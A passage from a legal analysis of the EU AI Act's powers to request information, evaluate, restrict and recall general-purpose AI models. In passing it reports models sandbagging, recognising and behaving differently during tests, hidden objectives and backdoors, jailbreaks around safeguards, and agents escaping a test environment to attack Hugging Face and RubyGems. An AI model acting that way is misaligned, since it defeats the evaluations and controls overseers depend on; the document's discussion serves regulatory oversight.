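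A provider must hand over confidential information, including trade secrets, if a valid request covers it. Under Article 78, the authorities must secure the data against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. These safeguards matter a great deal for information about compliance with Article 55, because a detailed description of how a company protects its model weights would be useful to anyone trying to steal them.

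Once the European Commission opens proceedings for a possible fine, its procedural rules add further protection for business secrets. The Commission can ask companies to identify the secrets in each document and justify their claims. If a company does not do so in time, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. If the Commission wants to disclose something a company considers secret, the company has a week to object, and the Commission must give reasons before disclosing it.

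Neither Article 91 nor the procedural rules mention legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers. The Court of Justice recognised this protection for competition investigations in *AM & S* (1982). It covers written communications with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state, if made for the company's defence. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court confirmed that the protection does not cover advice from in-house lawyers.

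If the same limits applied under the AI Act, privilege would not protect an American provider's memo from an in-house lawyer warning that a model's safety tests were inadequate, or similar advice from a New York law firm whose lawyers had no right to practise in the EU. The Court based privilege on the general right to a defence, so it would probably recognise privilege in AI Act cases, but the exact scope remains open.

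Companies also have a limited right not to incriminate themselves. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach, but that the Commission cannot force it to give answers that would amount to admitting the breach. If the same rule applies to inquiries about Article 55 duties, the Commission could ask when a provider tested its model, what the results were and who approved the release. It could not require the provider to explain why it released a model it knew to be unacceptably dangerous. The Court has also held that a company cannot rely on this right against a request it was free to ignore, so providers can use it against Article 91 requests only if those requests are compulsory.

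The *Orkem* rule would be harder to apply to providers that have not signed the Code. In competition cases, the Commission has to prove the breach, whereas a non-signatory has to show that its own methods are adequate. A request to describe those methods gives the provider a chance to defend itself. But a provider with no real method would have to say so or leave the question unanswered, and the Commission could treat silence as a failure to demonstrate compliance.

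## The 2024 law: the power to evaluate a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own tests on a model instead of relying on what the provider says about it. Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to give it access voluntarily, as OpenAI did in May 2026 for GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### The grounds for an evaluation

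Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

A compliance evaluation can concern any general-purpose model, including one without systemic risk, but the Office has to try to get the information from the provider first. The Act does not define when that information is "insufficient". A refusal to answer would surely count, and a complete answer may count too if it can be confirmed only by testing the model. For example, if a provider reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for attack software, the Office could have every document behind that figure and still not know whether it is right. The purpose of the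 information is to assess compliance, which probably includes checking what the provider claims, though the provider might argue that the Office should ask more questions before it tests anything.

The Office can evaluate only systemic-risk models for systemic risks. It does not have to request information first or suspect a breach, so it can examine a new danger even if the provider has complied with the Act. A qualified alert is one possible reason for an evaluation, but the words "in particular" allow others, such as an incident report. The Office could perhaps also use this ground to evaluate models released before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. A provider might object that this grace period also covers the duty to grant access.

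In both cases the Office must consult the Board first. Neither the Act nor the Commission's procedural rules set a deadline or form for the consultation, so in an emergency the Office could presumably ask for comments within a day or two. Through the consultation, representatives of 27 governments may learn which company the Office wants to test before the company does, and some of those governments have domestic AI companies to promote.

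### From dialogue to an access request

Before the Commission requests access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. The Office can use the dialogue to find out which versions of the model exist and what tools the provider's own testers use, so that it can request the right versions and tools. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the Commission to make this dialogue compulsory, arguing that a provider's existing documents might make access unnecessary. The Commission left it optional. A compulsory dialogue would have made it easy for a reluctant provider to delay access.

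Article 92(6) required the Commission to set out the detailed procedure in an implementing act. The Commission published a draft dated 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). It adopted the final rules on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers took effect.

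When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusing. If the request is for a compliance evaluation, the Commission would presumably have to explain why the information it already had was not enough. Article 91 does not require reasons for a request for information.

The request is a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, it can also set a minimum speed and capacity. Without these minimums, a provider could grant access but limit the Office to a few hundred answers a day, when one series of tests may need tens of thousands.

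Article 92 provides for access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural rules add access to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. This can include all the access that the provider's own employees have.

BSA argued that this goes considerably further than the Act, and asked the Commission to delete source code, weights and employee-level access from the list. The objection to source code was weak, since Article 92 names it. The objection to weights was stronger because the article doesn't name them, but its phrase "further appropriate technical means" is open-ended and could cover them. The Commission kept all three. The final rules do require the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". BSA had asked for "necessary and proportionate",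 which sounds stricter, though the EU courts would apply the principle of proportionality anyway.

### What each kind of access shows

Source code reveals less about an AI model than about ordinary software, because the code that runs a model is fairly generic and the model's abilities lie in its weights. An evaluator could use the provider's code to check whether a safety filter examines every answer or only some, but no one can tell from the code whether the model could help design a virus.

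With query access, an evaluator sends prompts through an API and reads the answers, as a customer would. If the model gives correct instructions for a nerve agent, the evaluator knows that it can. A refusal proves much less, because the model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but decline to share it, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers can try only a small part of all possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on their methods. Query access has also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers).

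Access with the safeguards off removes much of this ambiguity. A provider can offer a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. The evaluator then sees what the underlying model can do, and can compare it with the version customers use. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to state that evaluators can have both versions. The final rules do not mention this explicitly, but employee-level access would include a helpful-only version if the provider's staff use one. It is less clear that the Commission could make a provider create one.

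Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The raw reasoning trace can include reasoning about withholding an answer, which helps an evaluator tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, from real inability. Uuk cites the testing organisation METR, which warned in 2025 that its tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Traces are imperfect evidence because they may omit some of what influenced the answer.

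Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. This can remove refusals and bring out abilities that prompting missed, so it gives a better estimate of the model's maximum capability. But training can also teach the model something new, so evaluators need to interpret the results carefully. If the model's biology scores jump after a few hundred examples, it probably had most of the knowledge already, whereas it may have learned that knowledge from the evaluators' data if they gave it extensive specialist training.

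Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Evaluators can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns associated with, for example, lying. Gradients show how small internal changes would affect the output, so evaluators can use them to search for weaknesses systematically instead of guessing at prompts. Charnock and colleagues report that attacks on a model's internals can uncover dangerous capabilities that queries miss. A provider can offer much of this access through a special API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

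A copy of the weights lets evaluators do all of this on their own machines, out of the provider's sight. It also prevents the provider from giving the Office better-behaved answers than it gives customers. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure can also check for this by comparing the digital fingerprint of the files they tested with that of the files serving customers. If a provider has published its weights, the Office can download them, but it would still need the provider's help to examine the training data or the safeguards in the provider's own products.

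More access to a model does not always give a better audit result. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied how much of a model's internals an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large the auditor's analysis program was. Queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the answer to a different question. In tests of spotting lies by four language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with new types of lie.

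The first two experiments used small models trained for the purpose, and none of the three measured dangerous capabilities. A provider could still cite them to argue for giving the Office more queries instead of the model's weights. The Office could respond by citing an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues describe, in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not.

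Signatories of the Code of Practice will find it harder to resist giving the Commission deep access to their models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Code asks them to give outside testers adequate access, such as access to activations, gradients, reasoning traces and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. A company that gives this access to testers it chooses can hardly argue that it is excessive when the Commission requests it. But BSA is right that the Code does not require signatories to hand over weights.

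### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with customers, or hide what it can do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

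The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores do not show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it then acts differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside tester declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. The Office could face the same problem after a long legal process to get access to a model.

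Access to a model's internals offers a partial remedy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* examined six models and found that the activations of each indicated, with moderate accuracy, whether it was processing a test prompt or an ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests. When they adjusted its activations, it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

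The Office could try this only if it could change a model's internal state as well as inspect it. BSA wanted the Commission to limit the rules to inspection, because it feared officials might alter a model in live use. The Commission kept the word "modify". Evaluators can avoid the danger by working on a separate copy of the model.

### An example: checking a claim about biological weapons

A provider might report that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. This could mean that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but safeguards keep users from getting it. The Office would have to check these two possibilities separately.

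The Office would start with the provider's full test reports and transcripts, which would show which version of the model the provider tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers report results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. The Office could also ask how much sensitive biology data the provider removed from the training data, and how much it thinks remains.

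To test the model's knowledge, evaluators would need a version with the safeguards off, and they would have to give it suitable tools and enough computing time. They might ask it to plan an experiment with a harmless microbe or work out why a laboratory step failed. The Future of Life Institute reports that, under the Code, signatories should test their own models with resources that match those of likely attackers, so it would be odd for the Office to run a weaker test. If the model did badly, evaluators could read its reasoning traces for signs of sandbagging and then fine-tune it to see whether its scores jumped. They could also check its activations for signs that it was treating the exercise as a test.

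High scores would not show whether the model's help is meaningful, because that depends on what people could do without it. The Office could recruit volunteers with similar training, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how well they perform a harmless laboratory task. This requires only query access, but many people would need it for weeks, with the safeguards off. The procedural rules set no minimum length for an evaluation, although Uuk had asked for one that reflects a model's complexity and risk. By comparison, Charnock and colleagues say the Code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most outside tests.

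If the underlying model were capable, the provider's claim would depend on its safeguards. Evaluators would then try to bypass them in the version customers use, and seeing how the filters scored each attempt would make this more efficient. They would also have to examine the security of the weights, since a thief could run the model without the filters. If the provider had published the weights, the safeguards would offer little reassurance, because anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model to stop refusing.

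So to test this claim, the Office would mainly need to query the model with and without safeguards, read its reasoning traces and fine-tune it. It probably would not need the source code or its own copy of the weights. One convincing demonstration could disprove the claim. Failing to get dangerous help from the model would support the claim, but only to the extent that the evaluators had tried as hard as a determined attacker would.

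### Who does the testing, and how securely

The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation. All must meet the panel's standards of expertise and independence. The Commission can appoint panel members directly. It finds other experts through an open call, from which it can build a standing list, or through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures. These experts work for the Commission, unlike the outside testers that signatories engage under the Code.

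When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Uuk considers this weak by EU standards. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests over the past five years. But he accepts that few people can test frontier models, and suggests letting experts come straight from industry until August 2028.

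The Commission adopted some of his other suggestions. The final rules require experts to declare their interests, which the draft did not, and let the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. They do not include the ban he proposed on joining a provider within 12 months of the appointment, so an evaluator could still be hoping for a job at the company whose model they are examining. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can end the appointment in response to an objection if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

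Deep access creates security risks. BSA cites the research organisation RAND, which counted 38 ways to attack a model's weights. BSA argues that the weights should stay in the developer's custody while officials work through a controlled API or a secure environment. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar precautions, including on-site testing and accounts that expire automatically. The procedural rules allow such arrangements but do not require them. The Commission must assess experts' security before appointing them, and the experts must maintain suitable protection throughout. Testing on the provider's premises would often satisfy both sides, and the AI Office has sought expert advice on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

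The most contentious rule lets the Commission make a provider disable logs that could record what the evaluators do. Uuk supports it because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt its model to them. BSA replies that without logs a provider cannot check that officials used their access only for the stated purpose, and it proposes a jointly agreed log instead. Uuk is right about the Office's test questions, which a provider has little need to see, but BSA is right about the model's weights, because recording who copies them is basic security, which Article 55 requires. The Commission can have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary", so it could hide the questions and still let the provider record file transfers.

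The final rules do not oblige the Commission to publish anything about an evaluation, so the public may never learn the result. Uuk had asked the Commission to publish summaries with trade secrets removed.

### Models not yet on the market

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published when the powers took effect, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act does not clearly support this. It exempts research, testing and development before release, and its definition of general-purpose AI models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Read literally, these provisions would let a provider refuse access to a model it was still testing.

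The duties to notify the Commission and to assess risks can both begin during development. They would achieve less if the Office could examine the model only once the public was using it, which is an argument for reading the power to evaluate as starting before release. But a provider could meet both duties without giving anyone else access to the model.

The Commission's procedural rules let it order interim measures in urgent cases, on a preliminary finding that a provider has broken the law. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", which seems to imply that the Commission can act before a release. However, the Act gives the Commission no power to order interim measures, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements, so a provider would have grounds to challenge such an order.

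The Office has a better case for evaluating an unreleased model if the company already uses it for its own business, because the Commission treats some internal use as placing a model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models built into a company's internal systems, and argues that the research exemption covers only models used exclusively for research. On this view, the Office could evaluate a model that a company's engineers use every day to write code for its products, but not one that runs only in a test environment. In practice, a company may use the same model for product work and testing in the same week. Test environments also do not always confine the models inside them. Goyal and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents escaped from one in 2026 and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

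The Office can prepare for an evaluation even if it has to wait for the model's release. If a provider notifies the Commission midway through training, the Office may have months to consult the Board, help choose experts and ask the provider about its tests. The Commission could then request access on the day the model comes out.

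## The 2024 law: mitigation, market restriction, withdrawal and recall

The Commission can request measures under Article 93 if an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, or if a provider's answers show that it has neglected a duty. Under point (a), the Commission can ask the provider to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Under point (b), it can ask for mitigation if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Under point (c), it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Every measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and point (c) adds no other condition. The European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text as at 27 July 2026, shows no changes made by the Digital Omnibus.

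### The missing reference to Article 55

Point (a) covers the basic duties of all providers but does not mention Article 55. Read literally, it does not let the Commission order a provider to run adversarial tests, report an incident or protect its model's weights. That would make the strictest duties harder to enforce than the basic ones.

The omission could be a drafting slip, but it also fits the structure of Chapter V, which puts Articles 53 and 54 in one section and Article 55 in another. Legislators may have meant point (a) to cover the basic duties and point (b) to cover systemic risk. That would still leave a gap, because Article 55 also requires testing and incident reports, which are not mitigation.

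A provider fighting an order would probably start with Article 91, which names Articles 53 and 55 together when it describes the documents the Commission can request. The legislators evidently named Article 55 when they wanted to include it. The provider could add that Article 55 imposes its duties "in addition to" those in Articles 53 and 54, which suggests two separate lists of duties. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces this wording.

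The Commission's best reply is Recital 164 in the Act's preamble, which treats requests for measures as a way of enforcing providers' obligations in general and makes no exception for Article 55. But the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. The Commission could also rely on providers' duty to cooperate with it, which point (a) covers because it is in Article 53(3). This argument is circular, though, because providers must cooperate when the Commission uses its powers, and the dispute is about whether it has the power to request measures to enforce Article 55.

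Most commentators do not address the problem. The Future of Life Institute and Christoph both describe the power as covering a provider's obligations, without distinguishing between articles. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's overview, refers to "corrective or risk-mitigation measures". These short summaries contain no argument that point (a) extends to Article 55. A court might still agree with the Commission, but an order that relied on point (a) alone would be risky.

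The Commission can use the documentation duty to enforce testing only in part. Under Article 53, the provider of a systemic-risk model must keep technical documentation that describes its test methods and results, as set out in Annex XI. The Commission could therefore use point (a) to demand a missing test report. But a provider that had never run the tests could complete the documentation by saying so.

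The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without first requesting a measure. The risk of a second fine would give the provider a reason to comply, but a fine does not specify what the provider must do.

The gap is widest for incident reports. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident in which its agents attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. If this one did qualify, the Commission's practical option would be to request the facts the report should have contained under Article 91 and consider a fine. Testing the model would not show whether OpenAI had sent a report, filing one late would not count as mitigation,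 and withdrawing a model over a missing report would be excessive.

### Mitigation after an evaluation

Under point (b), the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a model's risk even if there has been no breach. For example, a provider might run every test and follow the Code of Practice but still have a model that helps people attack power grids. The Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems. As the law professor Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and national authorities must require action on them.

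The Commission needs evidence for a "substantiated" concern, though not proof that harm will happen, and "serious" presumably rules out small or far-fetched dangers. The risk must also be systemic and exist at EU level, so a model that gives bad tax advice would not meet this test, even if the evaluation proved the fault beyond doubt.

The evidence has to come from an evaluation under Article 92. Tests by the provider, a university or the British government's AI Security Institute would not be enough by themselves, though they could give the Office a reason to start its own evaluation. Providers often update a model every few months, and Article 93 does not settle whether an evaluation of one version justifies measures against the next. The Commission would have to show that the risk carried over, perhaps by repeating the most important tests.

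The Act does not define mitigation measures, but an American case from June 2026 gives an example. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because someone had demonstrated a way around their safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic trained a filter to block that method before making the public model available worldwide again. The Commission could request something similar under point (b), or ask a provider to check the identity of customers who use a risky function. Its request would be easier to defend if it specified the result, such as blocking a known jailbreak, and let the provider's engineers decide how to achieve it.

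### Restriction and withdrawal without an evaluation

Point (c) allows harsher measures than point (b), but the law's wording makes it easier for the Commission to use, because it requires neither an evaluation nor a systemic risk and covers every general-purpose model.

The Commission has described this power more cautiously than the text does. On 11 September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him from an AFP report and writes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Wilson Sonsini likewise describes the power as one for "serious cases". Christoph writes that legislators designed requests for information, evaluations and measures to escalate in that order.

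Article 93 contains none of these limits, but the principle of proportionality in EU law leads to much the same result. A measure must be suitable for its aim, it must be the mildest of the equally effective options, and its burden must not outweigh its benefit. If a filter would reliably stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, the Commission could not justify withdrawing the model.

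However, proportionality does not oblige the Commission to try every milder measure before a stricter one. A provider might refuse to let the Office test its model even though its own incident reports show that the model has twice helped to shut down a hospital network. If the Commission needed an evaluation before restricting the model, the provider could avoid the restriction by refusing access. A court would probably not accept that outcome, so the Commission can most likely use point (c) on its own when it has strong evidence from other sources.

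Providers would have a better argument if the Commission asked a company to keep its model off the EU market until it added a particular safeguard. A court could treat this as a way around the law, because it would amount to mitigation without the evaluation that point (b) requires. The Commission would strengthen its position by at least trying to evaluate the model first.

A restriction can also be fairly mild. Withholding one function from unverified customers may cost a provider much less than retraining its model, which the Commission might request as mitigation. It therefore makes more sense to compare the actual measures than to assume point (c) is always more severe.

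The Act sets out more of the procedure for AI systems than for models. According to Perez, a national authority that finds a system in breach must give the operator at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it, and must act itself if the operator does nothing. Article 93, which covers models, sets no deadline and does not require the Commission to consult the Board about a measure. The Commission's procedural rules for evaluations and fines don't appear to add either requirement.

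Article 93 also does not explain how a restriction ends. This omission is common. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume. A careful request from the Commission would state what the provider must show to return its model to the market.

### Why a request is binding

Unlike Articles 91 and 92, Article 93 does not state that a provider must do what the Commission requests. The Future of Life Institute derives this obligation from the general duty to cooperate in Article 53(3). The Commission can enforce it under Article 101 by fining a provider that fails to carry out a requested measure. It would not also have to prove a breach of Article 55.

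The Commission cannot carry out the measure itself, because its officials cannot switch off an API and Article 93 gives them no power over the cloud companies and download sites through which models reach users. Perez wants lawmakers to create emergency powers over this kind of infrastructure.

The Act does not explicitly require providers to build models that they can stop. Perez points out that only Article 14, which concerns high-risk systems, and the Code of Practice treat the ability to stop a model as a matter of design. Signatories of the Code also promise, in Measure 4.2, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. Each signatory decides for itself whether they are, but the Commission could ask a company why it had not applied its own criteria before the Commission requests the same step under Article 93.

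### Commitments that end a case

The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers during the dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can, by a decision under Article 93(3), make the offer binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

Commitments are the clearest way for the Commission to get binding mitigation without an evaluation. They also avoid the argument over whether point (a) covers Article 55. If the theft of a model's weights would create a systemic risk, the provider can offer to protect the weights better either way.

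Christoph compares the procedure to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law. The Court of Justice held in *Alrosa* (2010) that such promises can go beyond what the Commission could have ordered, because the company offers them voluntarily. To avoid a long case and a public finding against it, an AI provider might promise to sell its model's hacking functions only to vetted security firms and to pay an outside laboratory to attack its safeguards every three months.

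When the Commission accepts commitments under competition law or the Digital Services Act, it can reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments, or the company gave misleading information. Article 93(3) of the AI Act also provides for commitments, but the Act does not mention reopening a case. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by writing the conditions for reopening into its decision. The Digital Services Act also allows a fine for breaking a binding commitment, whereas Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to measures "requested" under Article 93. The Commission could try to argue that a commitment counts as a requested measure, or fine the provider for the underlying breach of Article 55.

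The phrase "no further grounds for action" also leaves unclear whether the Commission can still fine the provider for what it did before the decision. A provider would expect not to be fined, and would otherwise have little reason to offer commitments. Article 93 gives the provider's customers and competitors no right to comment on the offer, whereas in competition cases the Commission must publish a summary and invite comments before it decides.

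### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The definition of "making available on the market", which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* inserts into the text, covers models as well as systems. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing the further supply of a system. Recall means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the Commission applied these definitions to models by analogy, the consequences would depend on how a model reaches its users.

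| How users get the model | Withdrawal | Recall | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an API | The provider accepts no new EU customers | The provider also cuts off existing EU customers | Working out who is in the EU |
| In other firms' products | The provider stops supplying the model for new products | The provider cuts off existing products or gets their makers to disable their copies | The Commission's request does not bind the product makers |
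| As downloadable weights | The provider deletes its download pages | The provider asks people to delete their copies | It cannot find or disable the copies |

Withdrawal and recall are hard to tell apart for a model offered through an API, because it runs on the provider's servers and customers never hold a copy. Either would be quick. In the American case, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 offline, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. It removed both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. An EU measure would depend on location, which a company can estimate from billing addresses and network data. But the company would still have to decide how to treat cases such as a firm based in Singapore with fifty engineers in Paris.

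Agents can keep working after the provider has stopped accepting customers. Perez argues that point (c) covers only a model's presence on the market, but also notes that the definition of recall includes disabling a system already in use. If this definition also applies to models, a recall would require the provider to stop agents already running for EU customers.

Even a recall would achieve little against a model that the provider is still testing, because the provider cannot withdraw a model that it has not yet put on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the Act covers such models.

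When a model is part of another company's product, the request still goes to the model's provider. The maker of a translation app, for example, would not breach Article 93 by continuing to sell the app. If the app relied on the provider's API, it would stop working or switch to another model. If the maker kept a copy of the model on its own servers, the provider would need a contract that let it revoke the licence. National authorities could act against the app, but only on separate grounds under the rules for AI systems.

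A model is hardest to withdraw or recall once its weights have been published. The provider can delete the files from its own website and its pages on platforms such as Hugging Face, but other people may already have uploaded copies. Some common open-source licences, including Apache 2.0, are irrevocable, so the provider may have no right to demand that anyone delete a copy. Perez found that none of the forty instruments is addressed to the platforms that distribute models.

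A court would be unlikely to uphold a fine for failing to do something impossible, but the provider would still have to do what it could, such as publishing a warning and removing its own copies. The Commission could do the most about such a model before its release, but that is when the Commission's powers are least certain.

### From a weak answer to a restriction: a hypothetical case

Suppose an American company released a systemic-risk model in March 2026 and sells access to it through an API. It has not signed the Code. The Commission asks how many people can copy the model's weights and requests the full results of the company's tests of the model's hacking ability. Article 91 allows both requests because the information is necessary for assessing compliance with Article 55. The company sends a one-page reply saying that it follows industry practice and that its model refuses malicious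 requests.

The Commission could start proceedings over an incomplete answer, but the Office instead invites the company to a structured dialogue and learns that 400 employees can copy the weights. The Commission wants to order the company to reduce this number, but point (a) of Article 93 is a doubtful basis because the security duty is in Article 55. The Commission can use point (a) to demand the missing test results, since the company should have included them in its technical documentation.

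The Office finds the results too vague to settle the matter. After consulting the Board, it evaluates the model under Article 92 on the ground of insufficient information. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into a copy of a patient-record system used by hospitals in nine member states. Evaluators still get its help with the break-in in 6 of 50 attempts when the safeguards are on. At the company's offices, a tester with an ordinary employee account copies a dummy file as large as the model's weights without setting off an alarm.

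These findings would probably meet the standard in point (b), because the possible harm is serious, the test records substantiate it, and the risk affects hospitals in several countries. Under Article 94, the company has a right to comment before the Commission requests a measure. It offers to hire a security consultant within six months. The Commission declines to make this offer binding because hiring a consultant would leave both problems in place. Instead, it requests tighter controls on access to the weights and identity checks for anyone who uses the model for security work.

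The company secures the weights but refuses to check identities, because its competitors don't. The Commission then turns to point (c), which requires it to show that a restriction is necessary and appropriate. Withdrawing the whole model would be hard to justify, since most customers use it to write and summarise documents. The Commission therefore asks the company to block security work for EU customers until it introduces the checks. This restriction is easier to justify, because the company has rejected the milder measure and only the dangerous use is affected. If the company ignores this request too, the Commission can fine it under Article 101.

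The company might reply that the restriction is unsuitable, because a criminal outside the EU could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. The Commission could answer that a measure can be suitable even if it only reduces a risk, and that some attackers are in the EU. The Commission's answer would be much weaker if the company had introduced the identity checks but left the weights unprotected, because a thief can steal them from a data centre in Texas whether or not the model is on sale in Europe. Restricting sales would then serve only to put pressure on the company, and a court might ask why the Commission had not fined it instead.

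### Customers and companies that stay away

A restriction could hurt companies that use a model more than the company that makes it. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam told Help Net Security that being ordered to stop using a system until it complies could be more disruptive than a fine. Veeam sells backup and recovery software, so it has some interest in warning about disruption. Article 93 lets the Commission give orders to providers rather than users, but a customer whose provider switches off a model faces the same disruption as one ordered to stop using it.

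Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but advises software teams to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk. He recommends that they make it possible to change models by altering a setting, and rehearse the change once with a second supplier or a model they run themselves. This works well for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but is harder for a hospital that has spent months checking how accurately one model transcribes doctors' notes.

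Article 93 does not give these customers a hearing or compensation. The Commission should still consider them when it judges whether a measure is proportionate, and could, for example, exempt some uses or allow time to switch. It would also have to consider the protection Europeans would lose, because a model that can break into hospital software can also help a hospital find the flaws before attackers do.

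The threat of a restriction matters less to a provider that is prepared to stay out of the EU, because it has already accepted the loss of sales that a restriction would cause. Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family, released in September 2024, excluded companies based in the EU, although people there could use products built on those models. Meta had earlier blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar decision.

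Keeping a model off the European market may also leave authorities there knowing less about it, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suggests. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that European authorities had very little insight into the model because Anthropic had limited it to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. The case also suggests that a model can worry European authorities without being generally on sale in Europe. It is weak evidence about Article 93, however, because Anthropic restricted the model worldwide and the Commission's powers did not yet apply.

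A provider that keeps one model out of the EU is still bound by the Act if it sells others there. It must cooperate with the Commission over those models, and the maximum fine depends on its worldwide turnover. The threat to restrict a model should therefore matter most to companies that earn a lot in the EU and cannot easily replace that income.

Using the power could also have political consequences for the Commission. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act. Withdrawing an American company's best-selling model would probably provoke a stronger reaction. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, so the first use of Article 93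 is more likely to be binding commitments than a recall.

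## The 2024 law: fines and the provider's rights of defence

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that ignores a request for documents, access or changes to its model mainly risks a fine, so the Commission's other powers depend heavily on this one. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must present its case to the provider and let it respond. The provider can then challenge the fine in court.

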